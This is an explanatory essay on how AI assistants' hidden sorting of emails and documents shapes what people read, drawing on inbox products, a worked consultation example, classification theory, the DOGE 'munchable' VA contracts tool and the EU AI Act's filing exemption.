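# Silent categorization by AI assistants and its influence on human attention

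## How an assistant's sorting reaches a person's attention

In silent categorization, an AI assistant sorts material for a person who does not see the categories, the result or the reasons. The assistant may be a feature of an email program or an agent, which is software that runs on a language model and works through tasks by itself, with access to someone's accounts. It files a message under "Promotions", tags a sender as a key stakeholder, or groups two hundred reports under six themes. The person then reads only some of this material.

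Offices sorted their post long before they had computers, and spam filters have sorted email for decades. Language models widened the practice because they can sort text by meaning, into any categories someone names, and cheaply enough to cover an archive that nobody would have paid a clerk to go through. People also have more to sort. Voorhees (2026), in *How Agents Changed The Way I Manage Email*, recalls a "tidal wave of AI-generated pitches" that arrived during the year in an inbox that was already hard to keep up with.

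People disagree about how much an assistant's sorting matters. Some think that whoever sorts the material has already begun to make the decision, while others think sorting is clerical work that leaves every decision with whoever already had it. Following an item from its arrival to the point where someone reads it or fails to helps show what the two sides disagree about.

### Four steps

Someone has to choose a category scheme, which is the set of available categories with their names and boundaries. Apple Mail has four categories: Primary for personal and time-sensitive messages, Transactions for receipts and shipping notices, Updates for news, newsletters and social updates, and Promotions for marketing. The scheme determines which differences between items the sorting can show. A patients' group's newsletter and an alert from a social network both belong in Updates, so even perfectly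 accurate sorting won't separate them. Many schemes also have a residual category, such as "other" or "low priority", for items that fit nowhere else.

Next the assistant labels each item with a category. People who complain that a system misfiled something usually mean this step. Even a correct label can depend on evidence that favours some senders. Google's newest sorter for Gmail, for instance, identifies a user's important contacts from signals that include how often the user emails them and whether they are in the contacts list. A stranger may have a good reason to write but will lack both signals.

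The next step is to set a cut-off between groups. Urgency is a matter of degree, so something must fix where urgent mail ends and ordinary mail begins. Suppose an assistant rates four emails for urgency at 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.65 reduces the number sent to the top of the inbox from three to two. A cut-off can also be set in words, as in the instruction "only tell me what really matters", or by limited space. A morning summary with room for five entries leaves out the sixth email, however pressing it is.

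Finally, the label triggers an action. It can change the order of a list, route the item to a folder or a colleague, send or withhold a notification, or determine how long an archive keeps a record. Without such an action, the label is only a word attached to a file. The effects of a "low priority" label can range from turning a subject line grey to starting the countdown to a document's destruction. Triage is sorting by urgency or importance, so that people see some items first and others late or never. Demotion is making an item less visible without removing it.

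Most users can see the start and end of this sequence, which are the tab names and the resulting layout. They usually can't see the exact boundary of each category, the evidence behind an email's label, or where the cut-off is set. Some sorting errors are also easier to notice than others. A user who finds a shop's advertisement at the top of the inbox notices the error at once, but a user whose accountant's question went to Promotions sees no sign of it in the inbox.

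### What makes the sorting silent

Under the definition, sorting is silent if even one of three things is hidden from the person (the scheme, the result or the reasons), so silence comes in degrees. Someone who opens a tab in Gmail sees the category's name and which messages are in it, but not why they are there. Someone who gets a text from an agent about two emails sees even less, because the agent has in effect labeled the other ninety "not worth a text" without showing that label anywhere. A filter that a user writes for herself, such as "everything from my bank goes in the Bank folder", is automatic but not silent.

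Under this definition, sorting is silent for a person who never sees why an email went where it did, even if the sorting is accurate and the company describes its categories on a public help page.

Summarizing, recommending and advising are different activities, although one product often does all three. A reader who doubts a summary can compare it with the original. A recommendation is visibly a suggestion, so the user knows that the assistant has selected something and can decline it. Open advice makes a claim, usually with reasons, and a person can argue with both. Sorting leaves the item's text intact and makes no explicit claim about it. The difference matters most when something goes wrong, because a reader may notice that a summary seems doubtful and check it, but nothing about a misfiled email prompts them to check.

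### Inboxes and email agents in late 2026

Gmail, which has three billion users by Google's count, sorts incoming mail into tabs such as Primary, Social and Promotions. In January 2026 Google announced a further layer of sorting, AI Inbox, which "filters out the clutter", according to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*. AI Inbox uses email frequency, the contacts list and relationships it can infer from the content of messages. Google's help page, *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*, describes two sections. "Suggested to-dos" lists high-priority items with a line on what the user must do, such as pay a bill by a certain date, and "Topics to catch up on" contains short digests of matters scattered over several threads.

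AI Inbox draws only on the Primary tab, so Gmail's older sorting into tabs limits which messages it can use. If a notice about a cancelled flight lands in Promotions, it cannot become a to-do, even if the language model would have understood it. Users can open the email behind an entry, mark the entry as done, remove it, rate it, or hide the whole feature. Except for hiding the feature, these controls apply only to entries that AI Inbox displays, so users cannot rate the omission of a message.

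*I thought I'd hate Gmail's new AI Inbox, but it's surprisingly great* (Android Authority, 2026) is a favourable review by someone who used the feature for some weeks. Its best example is a warning about unauthorized parking, which AI Inbox found in an email with the subject line "A new post has been added to the wall". The reviewer would probably have skipped that email. But when the reviewer and a partner received the same email, AI Inbox sometimes highlighted it for only one of them, and they couldn't tell whether this was sensible tailoring to two different people or noise. The reviewer suspected that the feature filtered out too much and wanted to specify which emails it should always surface. Mehta (2026), in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*, reports that Google began extending AI Inbox in October 2026 to Workspace, its paid service for organisations,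 though still only in English and in the United States. Personal accounts need a paid AI plan.

Apple Mail reduces the effect of a wrong label by also listing messages from Transactions, Updates or Promotions under Primary when they contain time-sensitive information. This protection depends on a second judgement by the system, about which messages are time-sensitive. On recent iPhones, Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, makes a third judgement by selecting the most important messages for display on the Primary screen, though users can switch this off (Creative Techs, 2025).

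Agents affect attention more than sorted inboxes do, because the user may not look at a list of mail at all. Anthropic opened a research preview of one such agent, Claude Duet, on 21 October 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Duet* promises that the agent "messages you when something needs you", which implies that it both categorizes items and sets the cut-off for alerting the user. OpenAI introduced always-on agents called dots in ChatGPT on 29 September. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that, within a month, some American subscribers could get unprompted texts from their dot with updates "that may be relevant for you". When no alert comes, a user who relies on the agent can't tell whether there was no urgent mail or the agent failed to flag it.

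The checks that makers put on AI agents apply mostly to actions. Owen (2026) writes in *What Claude Duet means for your workday* that Duet asks for approval before it sends a payment or deletes something, and that Anthropic warns the agent can misjudge what is urgent. Leaving an email out of the morning brief does neither, so it does not trigger a request for approval. The same gap exists outside email. One of OpenAI's examples of a workplace agent reviews feedback, groups related items, summarizes the themes, suggests who should follow up and escalates high-priority issues. A person must approve its draft tickets before submission, but a complaint that fitted none of the groups may never have become a ticket for that person to review.

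Some users and makers give the sorter less discretion. TechRadar's *I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went* describes its writer allowing ChatGPT to interrupt only for messages that created an actual obligation. Kagi, whose email service is in public beta, lets users write sorting rules as sentences, for example that anything from a child's school is important, and switch off any rule, including the built-in ones. Each highlighted item links to the email behind it. Users can therefore see and control the scheme. The second step remains, since the software must still work out whether a newsletter from a football club that trains at the school counts as "from the school".

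Product pages are a poorer source on how a user's own vigilance changes, but Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*, describes what happened to his. Siegler, a technology columnist, was testing Duet, dots and a rival from Meta called Muse, and had each of them report every morning on the key things in his inbox. At first he kept checking the inbox himself, but within a few months he was comfortable not doing so, because the agents seemed very good at knowing what mattered. He still refuses to let them write his replies, since he wants to know what goes out in his name, though he has handed over the invisible task of sorting. His good opinion of the agents now rests on weaker evidence, because when he doesn't check, he learns of a missed email only if the sender tries again or one of the three agents mentions what another left out. This is one man's half-joking account, but he expects "my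 AI agent didn't flag this for me" to become a common excuse.

### A worked example

In an invented case, a ministry consults the public on a draft rule. An assistant tags each response "organisation" or "campaign", using "campaign" for the near-identical letters that pressure groups ask their supporters to send. The official in charge reads 80% of the responses tagged "organisation" and 5% of those tagged "campaign". Sixty small charities reply, and many of their responses borrow paragraphs from their umbrella body's template, so a reasonable clerk might hesitate over how to tag them.

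An official reads 80% of responses tagged "organisation" and 5% of those tagged "campaign". If the assistant tags all sixty responses "organisation", the official reads 60 × 0.80 = 48 of them on average. If it tags forty "campaign" and the rest "organisation", the official reads 20 × 0.80 + 40 × 0.05 = 18 on average. In both cases the text of the responses is unchanged, and a search of the ministry's database would still return all sixty.

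The loss of thirty readings equals the number of replies that moved times the gap between the two reading rates: 40 × (0.80 − 0.05). If the official had read 60% of the campaign letters, only eight readings would have been lost with the same forty tags. The official created the gap and the assistant applied the tags, which is one reason it is hard to say who kept the charities from being heard.

An average can also understate what the official misses. Suppose only three of the forty replies point out that the rule would stop volunteers from driving patients to hospital. If all three are tagged "organisation" and the official decides independently whether to read each one, the chance that all three go unread is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they are tagged "campaign", the chance is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. An official who read none of the three could report in good faith that no respondent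 had raised the problem.

A change at any of the four steps could prevent this. The ministry could add a category for organisations that use a template. It could have the assistant look at who signed a response before looking at the wording, or raise the share of borrowed text needed to classify a response as a campaign letter. Or the official could read more of the second pile.

### Where the views part

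The arithmetic is not in dispute, but it rests on several assumptions, and people who disagree about silent categorization mostly disagree about those. One assumption is that the official goes by the tag. An official who glances at each response before skipping it might notice a charity's letterhead and read on, in which case the tag would have had little effect. Or the tag might affect how the official interprets the letter, through anchoring, the influence of a first suggestion on a later judgement. Experimenters have tested how far people follow a label when they can see the item itself.

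If nobody opens a reply, nobody can use its contents to correct a wrong label. The reply may still reach a reader another way, for example if a charity telephones to ask what became of its submission or a colleague searches for the word "volunteers". In those cases demotion only delays the reply, but without such a route it comes close to removal. Researchers who study feeds and inboxes have measured how much placement alone changes what people read.

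The direction of the mistakes also matters. An assistant that misfiles large and small organisations equally often leaves the official with a smaller but fairly balanced selection. The hypothetical assistant's mistakes put charities that copy from templates at a disadvantage, and these charities are likely to lack policy staff. An official who relies on it will hear less from small charities in every consultation, and this will not even out over time.

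The remaining disagreement is over whether anyone can check the sorting. Those who regard sorting as clerical can correctly point out that every response is still on file and that a suspicious official can look. But this may be less of a safeguard than it sounds. If the forty misfiled charity responses are in a pile of four thousand campaign letters, a random sample of fifty from that pile will contain an average of 0.5 misfiled responses.

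## The view that sorting is part of the decision

On this view, the assistant that tagged the charities' letters helped make the ministry's rule. It wrote none of the text, but it largely determined what the official knew while writing it. Scholars developed most of the argument for this view long before language models existed, in studies of medical records, local politics and company managers.

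### How a scheme drops out of sight

Bowker and Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999) studies large classifications, including the international list of diseases and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa, and describes such schemes as "ordinarily invisible". People argue over a scheme while drawing it up. Then they build forms, software and budgets around it, and new staff learn it as how things are. By then few people remember the argument, and changing the scheme would mean changing everything that depends on it.

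One of Bowker and Star's cases is nursing. Hospital records had no codes for much of what nurses did, such as calming a frightened patient, so this work was missing from the figures that administrators used. A group at the University of Iowa drew up a list of nursing interventions that included humour. Bowker and Star write that this also let managers measure and control work that nurses had previously done at their own discretion, so having a category doesn't always benefit the people in it. Each category, they write, "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They consider this unavoidable and don't propose that anyone stop classifying, but they want people to treat it as an ethical choice.

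They also examine residual categories. A count of deaths from "other" causes gives a total without showing what the dead had in common. If doctors file the first hundred cases of a new disease under "other", the disease will appear in the statistics only as a slight increase in that category.

An assistant can produce a scheme for categorizing two hundred reports in seconds, and nobody has to defend the boundaries between categories to a colleague. But a scheme made for one afternoon's reading is easy to discard. Bowker and Star's account of how categories become hard to change fits Gmail's tabs, which many people and companies have adapted to, better than it fits a one-off list of themes.

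### Keeping matters off the agenda

Political scientists had a related dispute in the 1960s. Robert Dahl and other pluralists studied power by examining who got their way in actual decisions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in "Two Faces of Power" (1962) that this method misses half of the subject. A group also has power if it can confine public discussion to questions that don't threaten it, which may leave researchers no contested decision to study. One of their examples is a professor who resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting but then sits through it in silence, so the minutes would record no disagreement. He might fear looking disloyal, or expect his colleagues to send the matter to a committee and forget it.

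If the official who missed the three letters about volunteer drivers wrote a report, it would resemble those minutes, and a pluralist who studied it would conclude that nobody had lost.

*Nondecisions and Power* (1975), a critique of Bachrach and Baratz, helps identify a weakness in the comparison. It argues that they fail to separate issues that someone covertly suppresses from issues that drop out because of a general bias in how an institution works. An assistant that misfiles charities is usually an example of general bias, since nobody intended the result. Those who think that sorting is part of the decision can accept this, because their claim is that sorting affects the outcome, and it can do so without anyone intending it, although intent would matter a good deal to blame.

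### Who counts as a stakeholder

Assistants also sort people, for example by tagging a sender as a key stakeholder. In *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997) tried to explain how human managers make this judgement. They define salience as how much priority managers give to one party's claims over another's, and they trace it to three attributes. Power is the ability to get the firm to do something it otherwise wouldn't, through force, money or reputation. Legitimacy means the claim seems proper by the standards of the surrounding society. Urgency means the claim is important to the party making it and can't wait. The more of these attributes managers see in a party, the more attention they give it.

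| Attributes that managers see | Class of stakeholder | Expected salience |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Dormant | Low |
| Legitimacy | Discretionary | Low |
| Urgency | Demanding | Low |
| Power and legitimacy | Dominant | Moderate |
| Power and urgency | Dangerous | Moderate |
| Legitimacy and urgency | Dependent | Moderate |
| All three | Definitive | High |

The theory concerns what managers perceive, and their perceptions can be wrong. Suppose that families living downstream of a factory write to its owner about a smell in their water. Their claim is legitimate and urgent, but they can't force anyone to act. This makes them dependent stakeholders, who need a more powerful ally or a well-disposed manager. If an assistant misses the urgency because the letter is polite, they become discretionary stakeholders, whom the company can put off along with requests for charitable donations. If it misses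 the legitimacy instead, they become demanding stakeholders, whom Mitchell and colleagues liken to mosquitoes buzzing in a manager's ears.

A wrong tag can also attract the wrong kind of attention. If the assistant mistakes the families for a well-funded campaign with no proper claim, they land in the dangerous class, and their letter may go to the company's lawyers when it should go to an engineer. Mitchell and colleagues' 1997 article proposes a theory and does not measure how often managers behave like this. But the theory explains why an assistant that judges importance from job titles and past correspondence would tend to favour the powerful, since these are better evidence of power than of the other two attributes.

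### What a category's name can do

Thousands of other libraries rely on the Library of Congress's list of subject headings. In 1980 the library created the heading "Aliens, Illegal", which it changed to "Illegal aliens" in 1993. The Los Angeles Times (2016) reported that a Dartmouth College student named Padilla kept coming across the phrase while doing research, and that in 2014 her student group asked the library to replace it with "Undocumented immigrants".

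The library at first refused, and most of its reasons concerned who the category covered. In its decision, which Taylor (2016) reposted in full, the library pointed out that many of these people do have documents of some kind and that not all of them intend to settle. *Black's Law Dictionary* also used the old term. But the library accepted that the phrase had become pejorative, and in March 2016 it announced it would use two headings together, "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration". It wanted to name the act of living somewhere without permission and stop describing the people as illegal. Roll Call's *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term ‘Illegal Aliens’* (2016) put the number of catalogue records to revise at about 6,900.

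Within weeks, a member of Congress had introduced a bill to block the change, according to C&RL News' *Washington Hotline*. Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee then lost a vote on the issue by 25 to 24, PBS reported. In November 2021, the library replaced the heading with "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration", which kept the word "illegal" but used it to describe the act. The American Library Association's *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive ‘Illegal aliens’ Subject Headings* (2021) praised the decision.

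The wording affected which books belonged under the heading, as well as its tone. "Undocumented immigrants" would have been a poor fit for a book about tourists who overstay their visas, while "Noncitizens" alone also covers foreign students and tourists who are in the country lawfully. A librarian who renames a heading may therefore also have to change which books it covers, and readers will then get different books from the same search. The case shows that informed people can disagree for seven years about what to call one category. It doesn't show that anyone read different books because of the old heading, and the library removed nothing from its shelves. People could argue about the heading because the catalogue displays it. If an assistant had used "illegal alien" as a hidden tag for routing letters, Padilla would never have come across it.

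### The contracts marked "munchable"

In February 2025 President Trump gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to veterans, had about 90,000 contracts. On 17 March a software engineer named Sahil Lavingia began work there for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group then run by Elon Musk. He had no experience of government or health care. By his second day he had finished the first version of an AI tool to identify "munchable" contracts, his label for those the VA could cancel. ProPublica (2025), a non-profit newsroom, later obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts from a source.

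The tool gave an older OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. The model first extracted details such as the supplier and total value, writing "Not found" for any that it could not find. On a second pass, it decided whether the contract was munchable. ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces much of the prompt, which ranked contracts by their distance from the patient. Level 0 was direct care, such as a bedside nurse, and Level 1 was necessary consultants whose work the VA could not take over. The model was to spare both. Anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" was munchable, as was any service that VA employees could easily provide.

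Long lists of examples followed, and some of the examples conflicted. The list to spare included "maintenance of critical medical equipment", while the list to cut included "healthcare technology management", a common hospital term for looking after medical equipment.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged internet service for VA offices as too far from patient care, and it flagged many compliance audits that the instructions had expressly exempted. For a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, the model entered "not found" in every field and still chose "munchable". Its stated reason was that it had no evidence of direct clinical support. The published criteria included no option for uncertain cases, so "munchable" became the default, and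 a contract could receive that label because its opening pages were uninformative.

Lavingia and his colleagues corrected the tool, but ProPublica found that the only corrections for past mistakes dealt with contracts the tool had failed to flag. Lavingia thought someone at DOGE had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. ProPublica did not calculate what share of the 2,000 labels was wrong, so the examples show that serious errors occurred, but not how common they were.

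Lavingia then passed the results to VA employees. "I basically put munchable at the top and then the others below," he told ProPublica. The reporters found at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA had since cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in cancer research and another to analyse blood samples. The department did not disclose the tool's role in choosing what to cut, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025). But Lavingia had posted a version of the code online in late March, and some contractors wrote to ask him why they had lost their contracts or how to keep them.

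Lavingia agreed that the tool had made mistakes, but said that VA staff later corrected the wrong dollar values and that nobody ended a contract "without human review". He blamed a lack of time and the old models available to him. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he said. The VA's press secretary praised DOGE's vetting of contracts as a "commonsense precedent" and said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each case several times before any cancellation. Richard Blumenthal and Angus King, two Democratic-aligned members of the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025), were unconvinced. They asked the department's inspector general to investigate, and complained that the VA had never given Congress a complete and accurate list of the contracts it had cancelled.

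The tool's effect is easy to overstate. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025) dates from early March, before Lavingia started, so his tool can't have caused those cancellations. The total was also smaller than the department first said. *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the department's initial figure was $120.9 billion.

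### The argument and its weakest premise

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case for the view runs as follows.

1. People who have more material than time rely on sorting to choose what to examine.
2. For most material there are several reasonable ways to sort it, and they would lead the same person to examine different items.
3. Later readers will not look past the label. They will leave unopened what the sorting set aside, or accept the label on what they do open.
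4. Settling what a decision-maker takes into account is part of making the decision.

So whoever or whatever does the sorting makes part of the decision, even if someone else signs it. If that is right, the European Union's rule that treats some document sorting as low risk needs a better defence than the fact that a human makes the final decision.

Few people would dispute the first premise, and the library's seven-year argument over one heading supports the second. The fourth depends partly on what counts as a decision. A critic could say that the official who chose to skip most of the campaign letters made the whole decision, including the decision to trust the tags. The third premise is the weakest because it is a prediction about behaviour, and people sometimes look past a label.

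The VA itself provides a counterexample. In late February 2025, before the AI tool existed, VA leaders announced that they would end around 875 contracts they called wasteful. After another week of review, they took about 300 off the list, Military Times (2025) reported. But conditions were unusually good for catching mistakes, because someone had leaked the list and the public had protested. Suppliers and hospital staff also have a strong reason to object when contracts are marked for cancellation, whereas a charity whose letter is put in the campaign pile doesn't know there is anything to object to.

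Even motivated people may have little chance to object. VA employees told ProPublica that, in the rounds before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited the defence to 255 characters.

The two dozen cancelled contracts don't prove the third premise either. The reviewers may have read those contracts in full and agreed that the VA could do without them. Testing whether the label influenced them would require comparing their verdicts on similar contracts with and without the word "munchable". Experimenters have run such comparisons with other material.

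## The view that sorting is clerical work, and where European law draws the line

People who regard sorting as clerical work compare the assistant with what would happen without it. If the ministry receives 12,000 responses to its consultation, reading them all at ten minutes each would take one official 2,000 hours, or fifty working weeks. A clerk tagging them by hand at two minutes each would need ten weeks. If the minister wants a text within a month or two, there is no time for either. The official will read responses in order of arrival until time runs out, or pick those from familiar organisations, and both are also ways of sorting. An assistant that tags one response in ten wrongly may still give a small charity a better chance of being read than an unsorted pile would.

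Human filing is also a poor standard for judging an assistant. *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (1987), by George Furnas and colleagues, reports that when people were asked to name things such as editing commands and recipes, two people chose the same word less than a fifth of the time. Clerks should agree more often, since they pick from a fixed list of categories instead of inventing names, but they would still disagree about the small charities' letters. Some of an assistant's apparent mistakes will be cases on which two careful people would have disagreed. A lot of office filing also never gets done, as when someone saves a report to a shared drive as "final_v3" and relies on search to find it later.

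The remaining argument is that a person still decides. Every response stays on file, and only the official can weigh the arguments and sign the rule. Registry clerks sorted ministers' post for generations, and no one called them co-authors of policy. The clerical view also makes an official who skips most of the campaign letters answer for it. If the sorter made part of the decision, the official could pass on part of the blame, an excuse that Siegler expects to become common.

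The argument about blame is a good one, but it doesn't show how much the tags affected the result. An official can be fully answerable for a rule and still have missed an objection because of a tag. The arguments from volume and from human inconsistency show that an assistant may sort better than the alternative, but it can do that and still be very influential. So the clerical view also depends on the claim that ordinary filing involves too little judgement to affect the decision much. European legislators have adopted a version of that claim.

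### The exemption for filing

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are safety components of products such as machinery or medical devices. The others are for particular uses that Annex III of the Act lists under eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A provider, meaning the organisation that develops a system or has it developed, must manage the risks of a high-risk system, document it in detail and show that it meets the requirements before selling it. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system, must among other things assign competent people to oversee it.

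Article 6(3) lets a provider avoid these duties for a listed use if the system poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". *Article 6 Classification Rules for High-Risk AI Systems*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the original text, lists four conditions, any one of which is enough. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already completed, detect patterns and deviations in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or do a task that only prepares for an assessment.

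The legislators explained what they meant in recital 53, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 53* reproduces in full. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, which guide courts in reading its articles but create no duties themselves. As examples of a narrow procedural task, the legislators give a system that turns unstructured data into structured data, one that "classifies incoming documents into categories", and one that detects duplicates among a large number of applications. They say such tasks pose "only limited risks", and that using AI for them in a high-risk setting does not increase those risks. They list indexing, searching and other "smart solutions for file handling" as preparatory tasks.

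This is very close to the clerical view, and the legislators cite no evidence for it. They say a system has no material influence if it has no impact on "the substance, and thereby the outcome" of a decision. Someone who thinks sorting is part of the decision would reply that the evidence a person reads is the substance. If so, document sorting isn't harmless by nature, and the recital's example holds only for some kinds of it.

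### Labels that describe and labels that rate

One compromise is to distinguish labels that describe an item, such as "passport" or "application to primary school", from labels that rate it, such as "promising" or "not worth reading". On this view, only rating an item is part of the decision.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, largely follow this line. Under the draft, a system performs a narrow procedural task when it sorts applications to a school or university by the grade or level applied for. Such a system uses predefined categories and information the applicant provided, and it doesn't judge the applicant's suitability. But the Commission adds that the exemption doesn't cover all categorization. A system makes a value judgement if it marks material as "useful" or "less useful" for the assessor,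 or if it scores or ranks items. The Commission expects such systems to have "a broader impact on the assessment process".

A longer example in the draft concerns visa files. An AI system scans each file, converts the pages to searchable text and puts each item in one of several fixed folders, such as "identity documents", "travel itinerary", "supporting evidence" and "translations". It also marks attachments that are exact duplicates. The provider could claim the exemption as long as the system does not

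- rank documents in a way that evaluates them
- filter out or hide any of them
- label any of them "useful" or "less useful"
- suggest next steps or assess credibility.

Besides wording, these conditions cover actions such as hiding a document, which a system could do even if its label were neutral. Of the four steps from category scheme to action, the Commission has looked at the first and the last as well as the label itself. The scheme must be fixed in advance, so an assistant that reads two hundred files and invents its own themes for them seems not to meet the conditions.

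Even so, a descriptive label can keep a document from its reader. Suppose an applicant submits an employer's letter in English translation, and the system files it under "translations". An officer who looks for proof of employment under "supporting evidence" will not find it, even though the label is correct and the system has not rated or hidden any document. The small size of a visa file protects the applicant, because the officer can open all four folders in a minute. An archive of 50,000 documents would not offer that protection, and the example in the draft does not consider the size of the collection.

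The draft also lets a system flag incomplete forms so that the office can return them to be finished. This can delay an application, but at least the applicant finds out and can object if the form was complete.

In employment, the line between describing and rating separates CV parsers from tools that rank candidates. According to the law blog Data Protection Report (2026), the Commission treats parsers, which extract details such as qualifications and past employers, as exempt, and ranking tools as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the general public, gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as a typical high-risk use, though a recruiter might use "sorting" for either product. The Commission draws a similar distinction for software that allocates work. A system is not high-risk if it assigns tasks by neutral criteria such as location or availability, but it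 is if it uses criteria such as how reliable or responsive each worker has been.

For preparatory tasks, the Commission looks at how close the output comes to the final decision. A system that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions can be exempt because it supplies general information, but one that makes a recommendation on the individual case can't be. In one use listed in Annex III, sorting by urgency is itself the reason for the high-risk label. The entry covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending help. Legislators accepted document filing as low-risk, but not triage where a wrong label could delay an ambulance.

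### Linked systems, profiling and the person at the end

A provider might try to avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a system into parts that each look procedural, such as one that files documents, one that extracts facts from them and one that adds up points. The Commission's draft treats the parts as one system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A filing component that would be exempt alone loses its exemption. The Commission applies the same rule to agents that work through linked actions. If an agent files an asylum seeker's documents, summarizes those in one folder and drafts an assessment from the summary, its provider can't defend the filing as a separate clerical step.

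A procedural function linked to a high-risk system can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable and doesn't "structure or feed" outputs that materially influence the case. Read literally, "structure" could cover most filing, since the purpose of filing is to structure material. A final version may have to specify how much structuring rules out the exemption.

The rule on linked systems applies when one AI component feeds another. In the ministry's case, the tags feed a person, who then skips most of one pile. If the ministry replaced that official with a summarizing tool that skipped the same letters, the two components would be a clear candidate for joint assessment. With a human reader in the second position, the effect on the letters is identical, but the sorter's provider has a better chance of presenting it as a stand-alone filing tool. (Public consultations are not among the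 listed uses, so in practice the ministry's tool would escape either way.)

A system isn't exempt just because a human makes the final decision. According to the Commission, whether a system falls under a listed use depends on its intended purpose, which human involvement can't change. A provider cannot call a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Human oversight is one of the duties that come with a high-risk system, so it would be odd if providing it removed the system from that category. What the person does can still count as evidence that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory. But the Commission in effect bases the exemption on how little the system itself judges, rather than on the clerical view's usual first argument, that a person still decides.

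A system for a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, regardless of the four conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, interests or reliability. Merely grouping people by age, sex or height need not count as profiling, because it involves no prediction or assessment. A customs system that rates a consignment's risk from its route and container number does not count either, since it evaluates goods. The Commission gives the example of a tool that checks recruiters' decisions for deviations from company policy and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics in the process. The tool might have been exempt because it checks past decisions, but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

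This exception matters for assistants that tag senders. If a benefits office's assistant uses earlier letters to tag a claimant "frequent complainer" or "unreliable", it is evaluating a person, not just filing a letter under "correspondence", and would probably lose any exemption. The exception applies only to the listed uses, so a sales team's assistant can profile customers without becoming high-risk under the Act, although data protection law still applies to it.

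### Who applies the line, and from when

The provider decides whether its own system is exempt. Before putting the system on the market, it must document its assessment, including which of the four conditions applies and why, and why the system does no profiling. It must also register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to the authorities if they ask. Once a condition is met, no separate test measures the remaining risk, although the Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly and in light of the general rule against materially influencing outcomes. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale, can review the classification and fine providers who misclassify a system to avoid the rules.

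Self-assessment gives providers an incentive to find their own products exempt, because an exemption saves them a good deal of work. It also works better for questions about what labels a system can produce, which the provider knows, than for questions about how people respond to those labels. A provider may not know, for example, that officials in one ministry read one pile sixteen times as often as another.

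According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, the high-risk duties described here do not apply to those uses. Systems already in use on that date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

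The Commission originally proposed dropping the requirement to register exempt systems. The text that legislators adopted, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps the requirement but removes two entries from the form: a list of the countries where the system is available and a short summary of why the provider considered it exempt. A member of the public who looks up a filing tool will therefore see that the provider claims "narrow procedural task" but not the grounds for the claim, which stay in the provider's own file. The public can't see entries for tools used in law enforcement, migration and border control, which would include the filing tool for visa documents, because those entries go into a closed part of the database.

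The Act required the Commission to issue the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but it was still taking comments on a draft until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final text by the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so by early December, so the examples of the school and the visa file could still change. Even the final text will not be binding. The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on the Act's meaning, according to Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026).

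All of this applies only to the listed uses. Most of what AI assistants sort in offices falls outside them, so the high-risk rules do not apply and the provider needs no exemption.

| Sorting task | Status under the Act | Duties under the high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Filing newsletters in an office inbox | Not a listed use | None |
| Sorting school applications by grade level | Listed use, exempt | Written self-assessment and registration |
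| Ranking applicants to a school | High-risk | Full duties for provider and deployer |

Gmail's tabs, an agent's morning brief and the tool that tagged the charities normally belong in the first row. But a company's use of a tool can fall outside that row without the company noticing. Data Protection Report warns that an organisation that uses a general-purpose assistant for a listed purpose can itself become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties. A manager who asks the office chatbot to pick the ten best of three hundred CVs may have put the company in that position.

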